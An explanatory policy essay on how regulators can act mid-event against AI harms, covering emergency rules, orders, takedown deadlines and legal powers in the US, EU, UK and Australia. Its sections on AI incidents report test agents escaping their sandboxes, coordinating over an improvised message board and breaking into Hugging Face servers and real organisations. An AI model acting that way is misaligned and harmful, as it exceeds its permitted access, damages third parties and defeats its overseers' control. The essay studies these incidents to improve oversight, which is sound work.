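# Emergency rulemaking for AI harms in the middle of an event

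## What it means to regulate in the middle of an event

A mid-event intervention is an action a regulator takes while a harmful process is still running, when delay affects how much harm the action can prevent. Governments have had to act this way in elections, market crashes and pandemics. AI has added new cases, some that begin with a person misusing a tool and others with software doing damage nobody intended.

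A case from 2024 shows most of the difficulties. On 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, residents received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. The call reportedly reached thousands of people, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). The next day, the state attorney general's office said the voice appeared to be artificial and told voters to ignore the message (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit*, 2024). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, issued a ruling on 8 February, 18 days after the call and 16 days after the primary. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence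 Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices, so callers need the recipient's consent.

The FCC's ruling came 16 days too late for the New Hampshire primary but early for the rest of the 2024 campaign, so whether the agency acted in the middle of the event depends on how one defines the event. The FCC had already opened an inquiry on 16 November 2023 and had said that voice cloning appeared to fall under the old prohibition. No commenter opposed that reading, yet the agency took twelve weeks to get from the inquiry to a ruling.

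### Five instruments

Regulators have roughly five instruments for acting quickly, which differ in whom they bind and how much preparation they require.

An emergency rule is a general rule that an agency makes without the usual notice and public comment because the matter is urgent. In the United States, an agency may skip those steps if it finds "good cause" to consider them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and it must state that finding and brief reasons in the rule itself, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Good Cause To Waive Notice and Comment*. Serious threats to public safety can qualify (Congressional Research Service, 2025, reviewing the case law). The FCC's robocall ruling took effect on the day of its release, but it was not an emergency rule, because the agency was interpreting an existing statute and had asked for comment first.

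An emergency order binds named parties, at once or within days. After the robocalls, investigators traced many of the calls to the telephone company Lingo Telecom and its customer Life Corporation. New Hampshire sent Life Corporation a cease-and-desist order and the FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*. Such orders and letters are quicker to write than a rule, but they must be addressed to someone, and investigators needed time to find out whom.

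A takedown deadline is the time a platform has to remove content, counted from a notice or an order rather than from when the content was posted. If a false video circulates for a day before anyone reports it, and the platform then has 24 hours to remove it, the video can stay up for two days without the platform missing the deadline.

A halt stops an activity for everyone doing it, whether or not they did anything wrong. The best-known kind is the circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. A shutdown order, which is a government order to suspend, restrict or switch off an AI model, has the effect of a halt and the legal form of an emergency order, so these classes overlap.

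A contingency rule says in advance what will happen, who will do it, and what condition will trigger it. A circuit breaker is a contingency rule with a number for a trigger. Triggers for AI are harder to word. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, a level in line with the top tier of China's natural-disaster plan and with California's Senate Bill 53. A trigger in these terms requires officials to forecast harm rather than wait for it to occur. People also need to know what to do when somebody declares the trigger met. The checklist for national preparedness in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) covers whether an emergency plan extends to AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together, whether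 they have run exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and whether they have handled real incidents.

Officials can also devise any of the other four after the event has begun, which makes it an ad hoc measure.

### How harm builds up

Harm accumulates until an event ends, so an intervention can prevent more of it the earlier it takes effect. A regulator can affect only the harm still to come, and usually only some of that, because some people disobey and some copies stay out of reach. A measure takes effect when it starts to change behaviour, which may be well after an official signs it. Before then, somebody has to notice the problem, judge it serious, find a legal power to act and issue the instruction, and the target has to comply.

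How much harm an emergency measure can prevent depends on when the harm occurs, as two hypothetical cases show. If harm builds evenly over ten days, a measure that takes effect at the end of the sixth day can prevent at most 40% of it. If 90% of the harm occurs in the first two days, the same measure can prevent less than 10%.

An election ends on a fixed date, and much of the harm occurs that day. By 22 January the New Hampshire call had already gone out, so there was little left to take down, but any votes it suppressed would be lost on the 23rd. A correction could still prevent harm, and the attorney general addressed the specific falsehood by telling voters that voting in the primary did not stop them from voting in November. That could help only recipients who heard the correction before the polls closed. After that, a regulator can punish and deter, which may protect the next election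 but not the one just held.

A market crash can run its course in minutes. On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and then recovered within one afternoon. Much of the selling took place in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the main US share index. Between 2.32 and 2.45 one seller sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the exchange, CME, stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to rise. No official could have drafted a rule in those thirteen minutes, so only a mechanism already in place could act, and this one belonged to the exchange, not a regulator.

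A pandemic lasts months or years. Because infections multiply, a measure taken in the first weeks can do far more good than the same measure a month later. But a regulator who misses those weeks can still reduce harm, and has time to notice that a rule is bad and change it. The half-life of a post making a false health claim, the time it takes to receive half its total engagement, may be hours, but the belief it leaves behind can affect a decision about a vaccine months later.

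AI incidents can last hours or weeks, and the people responsible may find them late. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, went back over 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found three incidents in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. In one, which unfolded almost as fast as a market crash, the model published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in the roughly one hour before the registry's security systems removed it.

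Discovery took far longer. The earliest incident dated to April, but Anthropic did not find the incidents until 23 and 24 July. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Late discovery matters even when the break-in itself is short, because a stolen password stays dangerous until its owner changes it, and the harm can keep growing for months without anyone knowing.

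### The evidence dilemma

Evidence also accumulates during an event, so regulators have the least of it at the start, when action could prevent the most harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts, calls the general form of this problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

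Bengio and colleagues consider policy over years. During an event, regulators have to make the same choice in days or minutes, and the best evidence of harm is often the harm itself. The 2010 crash is an extreme case. It lasted part of an afternoon, but staff of the two US market regulators, who published preliminary findings on 18 May, did not publish full findings until 30 September, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

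The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows the dilemma first inside a company and then outside it. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and the intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided to let the test continue. A month before that, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

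That is easier to see afterwards. In June the on-call staff knew of a strange message board but of no victim. How bad their decision was depends partly on how many similar alerts turned out to be false alarms, since stopping for every alert has drawbacks. Still, they could have stopped the test, and stopping it then would have prevented the most harm.

An outside regulator would have had less information. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous system that had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company had logged more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them, so a government with full power to order a shutdown would not have known from the disclosure whom to send the order to. There was still harm to prevent, because on 19 July OpenAI's agents broke into part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.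 OpenAI did not name its own models as the ones involved until 21 July.

Preparation can shorten this stage. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. It switched to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

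The dilemma also weakens when a mistake would do little harm. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July after finding transcripts in which a model may have reached the internet, and identified the three incidents only the next day. A company loses little by pausing its own tests for a day. A regulator that suspends a product with millions of users on equally thin evidence takes a much larger risk, and will reasonably want to know more first.

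Two features of AI mean regulators have to act even earlier to be effective. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents act on their own, which leaves people less chance to step in before a failure does damage. Developers also cannot recall open-weight models after release, so an order to the developer would not stop the copies people have already downloaded.

### Three tests of whether it worked

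When people say an emergency measure worked, they may mean that the target complied, that the harm fell, or that the measure caused the fall. The harm may not fall even if the target complies, and if it does fall, something else may have caused it.

Compliance is the easiest to check, and regulators tend to have the figures, such as how many posts a platform removed and how fast. Lingo Telecom, which carried the robocalls, ended its service to Life Corporation after learning of them. But a platform can comply without preventing much harm, because it can remove every post it receives notice of, on time, after nearly everyone who was going to see them has done so.

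To find out whether harm fell, somebody has to measure the harm itself, such as votes or money lost, infections, or systems broken into. The count has to include harm that moved elsewhere, for example when people repost a banned video on another platform.

Causation is hard to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the measure, which nobody observes directly. A before-and-after comparison is a poor substitute because regulators tend to step in when things look worst, and many harms decline from their worst point anyway. Suppose a false post gets 1,000 views on its first day, its daily views halve each day after that, and the platform removes it at the end of the second day. Daily views drop from 500 to zero, which looks like complete success. But without the removal, the post would have collected only about 500 more views, so the removal prevented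 a quarter of the 2,000 total. With harms that grow, the error can run the other way. Infections may keep rising after a measure that works, only more slowly than they would have otherwise, and a before-and-after comparison would make the measure look like a failure.

The 2010 pause passes the first two tests. Trading stopped for five seconds, as designed, and prices recovered, but that does not show that the pause caused the recovery. The end of the big seller's selling can't explain it, since FOW notes that the seller's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2.51. But prices may have fallen far enough to attract buyers who would have come even without a pause. The events of a single afternoon are not enough to tell whether this or the pause caused the recovery.

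The FCC predicted that its ruling would deter harmful uses of AI, and fines can exceed $23,000 a call (Fortune, 2024). But two days before the ruling came out, New Hampshire announced that it had found the source of the calls (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update*, 2024), and a grand jury indicted the man behind them in May. If cloned-voice calls became rarer that year, the ruling, the investigation, the indictment and the publicity could each have contributed.

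Researchers get around this where they can find a comparison: shares that a halt did not cover, countries that adopted a rule later, or events that fell just short of a trigger. Events of the last kind exist only where somebody set the trigger beforehand. An ad hoc order to one company about one incident usually offers no comparison, so a regulator may be able to show that the company obeyed and that the harm stopped, but not that the company's compliance stopped the harm.

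## Finding a legal power that works within days

A regulator can act during an event only if a law already gives it the power, and the powers that work within days usually bind few people or expire quickly. In the United States, the options range from a new rule, which takes months, to an emergency order, which can bind people the same day.

### Making a new rule

In ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The wait is 60 days for rules with a large economic effect.

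Even an agency that has its text ready needs months to take comments and finalize a rule. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes two 2025 rules in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postponed deadlines for cutting pollution. The EPA put both into force before taking comments. Collecting comments, answering them and publishing a final version took four months for one rule and five for the other. At that pace, a rule proposed on the day of the New Hampshire robocalls would have become final in late May or June 2024, after nearly all the presidential primaries were over.

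The EPA had relied on the good cause exception. Agencies usually invoke it by issuing an interim final rule, which binds people on publication. The agency invites comments and is supposed to answer them later in a replacement rule.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has twice counted how often agencies skip the proposal stage. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies published no proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules between 2003 and 2010. They cited good cause for 77% of the major rules without proposals. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covered only major rules that agencies had labelled interim or direct final. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim rules they issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Use of these fast-track rules rose in the pandemic from at most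 ten a year to 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, so agencies can issue many of them when they have to.

Agencies often don't finalize interim rules. They invited comments on 115 of the 116, but never issued a final rule to follow 64 of them. An interim rule has no automatic expiry date, so it remains law until the agency replaces or repeals it, or a court strikes it down. Agencies also do less analysis when they act quickly. Only 18 of the 55 COVID-19 interim rules gave any information on economic effects, compared with 38 of the 41 interim rules issued before the pandemic. In its earlier study, GAO found that agencies often improved their rules when they did answer comments.

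Courts read the exception narrowly. A Congressional Research Service review of the case law finds that agencies tend to win when they can document a threat to safety. For example, a federal appeals court let the aviation regulator skip public comment on helicopter rules after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Agencies tend to lose when they speculate about harm or wait too long before claiming an emergency. Courts have treated delays of six to eight months as evidence that the matter was not urgent, although the Supreme Court accepted a two-month delay for a COVID-19 rule.

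Both conditions can be hard to meet for AI harms. Early in an event, the agency has few documented harms to cite. If people have been warning about the harm for years, as they have about election deepfakes, a challenger can ask why the agency didn't start an ordinary rulemaking after the first warnings.

An agency may have a better argument for skipping notice where the notice itself would set off the harm. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, courts let the energy regulator impose price controls without warning, because sellers who knew a freeze was coming would have raised prices first. A later court rejected the same argument about pipeline-type construction projects, which companies plan long in advance and cannot easily rush. By that reasoning, AI releases look more like prices, because a developer who learned that a ban on publishing a model's weights was coming could publish them the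 same afternoon. The agency would still need evidence that developers were likely to do so, since courts have twice rejected an unsupported prediction that notice of stricter asylum rules would cause a surge at the border.

An agency that wrongly claims good cause may still get most of what it wanted. Environmental groups challenged both EPA interim rules, and in both cases the agency issued a final rule before the court decided whether it had good cause. In July 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the second challenge, saying that even if the EPA had lacked good cause, "we could provide no meaningful relief". Hart-Curran and Kranz regard this as a way to evade the law, since the delay had already taken effect. It would also help a regulator who used an interim rule in good faith during an emergency, but no agency can count on it. In spring 2026 a district court threw out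 most of an interim rule on immigration appeals within three months of its publication.

### Stretching an old emergency power

Some statutes have their own emergency procedures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency temporary standard that binds employers as soon as it is published. OSHA must show that employees face "grave danger" from harmful substances or agents or from new hazards, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard also serves as a proposal for a permanent one, which the agency is supposed to adopt within six months.

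OSHA had used this power nine times before COVID-19. Challengers took six of those standards to court, and only one survived in full.

On 9 September 2021 President Biden announced that OSHA would require employers with at least 100 workers to make sure those workers were vaccinated or tested weekly. OSHA published the standard 57 days later, on 5 November. It covered about 84 million people. An appeals court in the South suspended it within days, another appeals court reinstated it in December, and on 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court suspended it again.

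The Supreme Court decided *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022) on the kind of danger the statute covers. The majority said that Congress must speak clearly to give an agency powers of vast economic and political significance, and that it had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, not public health in general. People catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events as well as at work. OSHA had never before issued a standard that reached so far beyond the workplace, which the majority took as a sign that the agency lacked the power.

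The government estimated that the standard would save over 6,500 lives and prevent hundreds of thousands of hospital stays. The Court declined to weigh that against the cost to employers because it said such trade-offs belong to elected officials. An agency therefore cannot assume that the size of a harm will make up for a doubtful legal power.

The three dissenting justices, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (2022), thought the wording of the emergency provision covered the virus, and stressed that employers could choose masks and tests instead of vaccination. Their reading is more natural if one looks only at the phrase about harmful agents and new hazards. The majority put more weight on the rest of the Act, which repeatedly refers to "occupational" dangers. The majority left OSHA room for narrower rules, such as rules for laboratories that study the virus or for unusually crowded workplaces.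 The Court decided only that the challengers were likely to win, but OSHA withdrew the standard later that month.

On the same day, the Court allowed a vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that take federal Medicare and Medicaid money. The government had taken the same two months to prepare this rule and OSHA's, and had published both on the same date without first taking public comment, so urgency can't explain the different results. The health department already had power to set conditions that protect patients in those facilities, and a rule to stop staff infecting patients was close to what it normally did.

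The two cases suggest that a regulator has a stronger case for using an old statute against an AI system if the system causes the same kind of harm, in the same setting, that the statute was written for. OSHA could plausibly issue a standard about a warehouse robot whose software makes it hit workers. If it tried to suspend a chatbot everywhere because employees also use it at work, it would be repeating the argument that failed in 2022.

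### Reinterpreting a law already in force

An agency can act faster still by issuing a declaratory ruling, which states how existing law applies where people are unsure, without making a new rule. The robocall ruling of February 2024 was one. The law firm Cooley noted in *FCC* (2024) that the agency could not have adopted a new rule at that stage, because its inquiry the previous November was not a formal proposal. So the commissioners said they were only "clarifying" and "confirming" the old restrictions.

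The last stage was quick. The chair announced the plan on 31 January, and the commission adopted the ruling on 2 February and released it on 8 February, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence*.

Such rulings cannot add to the law they interpret, and judges may read that law differently. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes for themselves. A year later, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, it held that trial courts are not bound by the FCC's reading of this same telephone statute in lawsuits between private parties. A judge could in principle decide that a cloned voice is not an "artificial" one, though this is unlikely because the ordinary meaning of the word favours the FCC. Courts would be less likely to uphold a more strained agency reading than they were before 2024.

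The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign law, faced a similar choice with a less helpful statute. The law forbids candidates and their agents from posing as speaking for an opponent in a damaging way, and forbids anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. In May 2023 the FEC received a petition asking it to declare that these bans covered AI fakes, and rejected it on a split vote. The advocacy group Public Citizen tried again on 13 July 2023, asking for a rule against deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign advertisements. The commissioners agreed unanimously to seek comments and received more than 2,000.

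On 19 September 2024, 14 months after the second petition and 47 days before the presidential election, the commission voted 5–1 not to start a rulemaking (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says*, 2024). The FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) explains that the commission declined because the statute is "technology neutral" and already applies to the fraud it describes, whatever tools people use to commit it. The commission would judge uses of AI case by case, and it issued an interpretive rule to that effect, much as the FCC had done.

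The chairman gave a fuller defence in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, arguing that the law bars only impersonation of a campaign. If an advertisement honestly identifies who paid for it, a fake video in which an opponent appears to say something shameful is closer to defamation, which state courts handle. A rule would not have applied to outside groups, as Public Citizen conceded. Cooksey added that the agency had no technical expertise, that campaigns had used little AI so far, and that several bills in Congress would grant the power the petitioners wanted the agency to claim. Restricting campaign speech would also raise a free-speech problem.

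Public Citizen thought even a limited rule was worth having because candidates had already used such material. It cited Ron DeSantis's campaign, which had shared AI-made images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the public health official. Ellen Weintraub, the commissioner who voted no, accepted that the agency's authority was limited. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, she argued that a faster FEC could have issued a rule before the election and settled practical questions, such as what counts as misrepresentation and when a disclaimer is enough. The interpretive rule left open whether faking a candidate's words or actions breaks the law.

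Cooksey seems right about how far a rule could reach. A ban on all deceptive campaign deepfakes would have stretched the statute much as OSHA stretched its own, and a court could well have suspended it before election day. Weintraub's point about timing is harder to dismiss. The commission could have issued its interpretive rule as easily in autumn 2023 as in September 2024, since it didn't depend on new technical knowledge. Campaigns would then have had a year to ask about doubtful cases.

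The delay has become worse since the FEC lost its quorum on 1 May 2025. Without a quorum, the agency cannot vote to use emergency powers. A year later, it still could not write rules, issue fines or give formal legal guidance, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026).

### Orders that take effect the same day

The fastest American power in this group belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act lets it suspend or impose requirements by order, without notice, when a sudden disturbance threatens fair and orderly markets. It used this power in 2008 to ban short-selling of financial shares. An order lasts up to ten business days, and the SEC can extend it to a total of no more than 30 calendar days if it finds that the emergency continues.

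A court may suspend such an order only if it finds, after a hearing, that the SEC acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, so the order is hard to stop before it expires. Congress could grant such broad power because it covers one industry that the SEC already supervises in detail, and because the 30-day limit reduces the damage from a mistake. A response to a harm that lasts longer needs another legal basis before the order expires.

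### Emergency powers in the European Union

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has three provisions for urgent cases. One of them, the crisis mechanism in Article 36, applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health. If a board of national regulators recommends action, the European Commission can require very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their part in the threat and take measures against it. The requirement can last up to three months, with one extension of up to three more. The platform chooses the measures, so the Commission cannot use Article 36 to order the removal of a particular video. A false video aimed at one country's election might not meet the definition of a crisis.

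Article 48 covers voluntary crisis protocols, which platforms and authorities draw up and rehearse beforehand, for instance to display official information prominently. Agreeing on them before a crisis could avoid disputes over informal government pressure like the one that reached the US Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*, but a platform can ignore a protocol without breaking the law. Up to the end of 2025, the Commission had not invoked Article 36 or launched a protocol under Article 48.

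Interim measures under Article 70 are closer to an emergency order. The Commission must already have opened proceedings against the company, find an apparent breach, and show an urgent risk of serious damage to users. It can then order the company to act for a set period, which it can renew.

The Commission came close to using this power in 2024. TikTok had launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, a version of its app that gave users points for watching videos, and officials feared that it would encourage addiction, especially in children. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it two days later and then promised to withdraw it permanently, a promise the Commission made legally binding in August. Up to the end of 2025, the Commission had not issued an interim order under the Act. The threat probably caused the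 suspension, given the timing, but TikTok had little to lose by dropping a feature that was weeks old and available in only two countries. A platform asked to switch off its main recommendation system would be more likely to wait for the order and fight it.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk found by an official evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make any promises the provider offers there binding.

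This power and the Commission's power to fine these providers have both applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations. Article 93 has no equivalent to Article 70's interim power, which has a lower standard of proof for urgent cases. Testing a model, putting the findings to the provider and agreeing a remedy could easily take longer than an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Withdrawing an open-weight model would also not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

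### Going through a court, and reaching abroad

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a judge decides whether to impose business disruption measures on a service. The regulator, Ofcom, can apply for them when a service has broken its duties and either fines or orders have not worked or the risk of harm is too great to try fines or orders first. A service restriction order requires companies such as payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with the service. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to block it. The court can make interim versions of both orders if Ofcom shows that a breach is likely and the risk of harm is too serious to wait for a full finding.

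These measures work against foreign companies that ignore Ofcom because they bind firms with a presence in Britain. But blocking a service also cuts off all its lawful content, and determined users can get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. A judge who knows this will want good evidence, which slows the process at the start of an event.

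Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can take a quicker first step by ordering platforms to remove material. On 15 April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley. The next day the commissioner ordered Meta and X to remove video of the attack within 24 hours. Meta complied, but X blocked 65 posts only for users in Australia, so Australians with a VPN could still watch the video.

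The commissioner went to the Federal Court, which on 22 April temporarily ordered X to hide the posts worldwide. On 13 May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend the order. The statute required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, and Kennett held that this did not require a worldwide block. He reasoned that such a block would let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see, and that courts abroad would probably decline to enforce it. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

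The order hid most of the material from ordinary Australian users within days, which was most of what the commissioner could expect. The worldwide block would have reached VPN users too, but it would also have let any government with a similar law set the limits for everyone. Kennett was interpreting one statute, so a parliament could write a broader one, but parliament could not make an American court enforce it. AI services raise the same problem, since a model that a regulator has suspended at home may still be available from a server abroad.

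### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | Speed | Duration | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule with notice and comment | Months at best | Until repeal | Usually too late for the event |
| US interim final rule | Immediate once written; two months to write in 2021 | Until replaced or repealed | Court may reject the claim of good cause |
| OSHA emergency standard | Immediate once written; two months to write in 2021 | About six months | Covers workplace dangers only |
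| Declaratory ruling or interpretive rule | Days to weeks, if the agency is ready | Until withdrawn | Adds no new power; courts may read the law differently |
| SEC emergency order | Same day | Ten business days, 30 calendar days at most | Securities markets only |
| EU crisis mechanism (Article 36) | Unused up to the end of 2025 | Three months, plus three | Platform chooses the measures |
| EU crisis protocol (Article 48) | Fast only if agreed beforehand | As agreed | Voluntary |
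| EU interim measures (Article 70) | Days, once proceedings are open | Set period, renewable | Needs an apparent breach |
| EU request to withdraw an AI model (Article 93) | No set time | No set limit | No interim version for urgent cases |
| UK interim restriction order | Depends on the court | Until the date set or the full ruling | Needs evidence of a likely breach |
| Australian removal notice | 24 hours | No set limit | Weak outside Australia |

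## Setting a takedown deadline short enough to matter

A regulator who can order a platform to remove a post must also decide how long the platform may take. After the Wakeley stabbing, Australia's eSafety Commissioner gave X 24 hours to remove posts, and laws elsewhere allow between one and 48 hours. How much harm a deadline can prevent depends mostly on how fast people would lose interest in the post anyway.

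### A formula for late removal

Suppose the engagement a post receives each hour (views, likes, shares and comments) falls by half every h hours. After t hours, the hourly rate is 2^(−t/h) of what it was at the start. From then on the curve has the same shape as the original, only lower, so the engagement still to come is the same fraction of the total. Removing the post at that moment prevents that fraction:

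share of engagement prevented = 2^(−t/h)

Under this assumption, h is also the post's half-life, so removing the post after one half-life prevents half of its engagement, and removing it after ten prevents about a thousandth.

| Half-life | Removed after 1 hour | 3 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 hours | 97% | 90% | 44% | 19% |
| 9 days | Over 99% | 99% | 93% | 86% |

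To prevent 90% of a post's engagement, a platform has to act within about 15% of the post's half-life. That is under five minutes for a half-life of 30 minutes, three hours for 20 hours and 33 hours for nine days.

These times run from posting, whereas a legal deadline usually runs from a notice, so the victim's delay in finding the post adds to the platform's delay in removing it. If a post's engagement has a 20-hour half-life and the victim finds it after 40 hours, even instant removal prevents only a quarter of the engagement. If the platform then takes the full 48 hours that US law allows for intimate images, removal prevents less than 5%.

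### How long posts last

Half-lives on real platforms span the table's whole range. *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026) gives averages of 52 minutes on X, 86 minutes on Facebook, 18 hours on Instagram and 10.6 days on YouTube. These estimates are rougher than they look. Graffius writes mainly for marketers, pools 5.6 million posts from many sources, and lists TikTok's half-life as zero minutes "with exceptions", which is hard to reconcile with videos that go viral.

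Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, used Twitter's own view counts, which the company had just opened to researchers. They checked about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over eleven hours and once more after a day. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to collect half its first-day views, while Graffius estimated a half-life of 24 minutes for Twitter in 2023. The difference matters for short deadlines. By the formula, removal after three hours prevents 21% of views if the half-life is 79.5 minutes, but only 0.6% if it is 24 minutes. A 24-hour deadline prevents almost no views at either half-life.

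But many tweets don't fade as neatly as the formula assumes. Pfeffer and colleagues found that some tweets get most of their views quickly, while others keep gaining views at a slowly falling rate. Between the first day and the third, views rose by more than 10% for about a third of tweets and by more than 50% for one in twenty. For that last group, removal after 24 hours would have prevented at least a third of the three-day views. The formula therefore underestimates the benefit of late removal, at least for posts that keep spreading.

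### Posts that lead to more posts

The formula also treats each post in isolation, although reposts draw audiences of their own. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled this with a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists also use it to model aftershocks.

In one model of how harmful posts spread, each post directly sets off n* more on average, much as one infected person infects others. If n* is 0.75, the original leads to 0.75 posts, those lead to 0.75 × 0.75 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts including the original. If the platform removes every harmful post a fixed time after it appears, n* falls, and so does the total.

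Small cuts in n* compound. If removal prevents a tenth of the direct reposts, n* falls from 0.75 to 0.675 and the total falls from 4 posts to about 3.1, a drop of 23%. On a topic where n* is 0.44, preventing the same tenth cuts the total by 7%. A deadline can therefore do the most good against the posts that spread the most, a result Schneider and Rizoiu call somewhat counterintuitive.

They fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022, about 479,000 with the hashtag #climatescam and 279,000 with #americafirst or a variant. Half-lives were typically 7.5 minutes for #climatescam and 14 minutes for #americafirst. Removal within 24 hours would have reduced harmful posts by 29% for #climatescam and 13% for #americafirst. To get a 20% reduction, the platform could have waited more than 24 hours for #climatescam but only 2.2 hours for #americafirst.

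The simple formula implies that removing a post after 24 hours prevents almost nothing if its half-life is 7.5 minutes. Schneider and Rizoiu get a higher estimate because they assume that attention falls steeply at first and then very slowly. Their fitted values imply that about 14% of a #climatescam post's direct offspring appear after the first day. Compounding over successive generations of offspring roughly doubles that to 29%.

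They concluded that a 24-hour deadline can work even on Twitter against the most harmful content, and advised people who flag posts to concentrate on that content. But the 29% is better read as an upper limit, because the model starts the clock when a post appears, not when somebody reports it, and assumes the platform finds and removes every harmful repost on time. The paper also attributes the 24 hours to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which tells platforms only to act "expeditiously" and "in a timely manner".

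A regulator has more time to act against a false story than against a single post, because the story outlives the posts that carry it. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated a platform that removes everything matching the search terms for an emerging story. Removal after 30 minutes reduced posts on the topic by 94%, and removal after four hours still reduced them by 56%. Removal this broad would also delete corrections and jokes, and few platforms could identify and check a false story in half an hour.

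### What removals achieved on Facebook

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, measured removals on Facebook around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They used another research team's daily collection of public posts from 2,551 US news publishers and counted a post as removed if it disappeared between one day's collection and the next. They estimated how much engagement each removal had prevented by looking at how surviving posts from the same page gathered engagement over time, and they treated viral posts separately. When they tested the method by treating 10,000 surviving posts as removed, the total error was below 5%.

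| Period | Removals per day | Predicted engagement prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December to 3 January | 183 | 21.2% |
| 4 to 11 January | 146 | 25.8% |
| 12 to 15 January | 575 | 14.9% |

Facebook announced on 11 January that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of people who denied that Biden had won. Removals then tripled, but nearly half the posts were more than 30 hours old, and removing those prevented only 0.6% of their predicted engagement. Facebook removed the most posts in the period when its removals were least effective, so the number of removals was a misleading measure of its performance.

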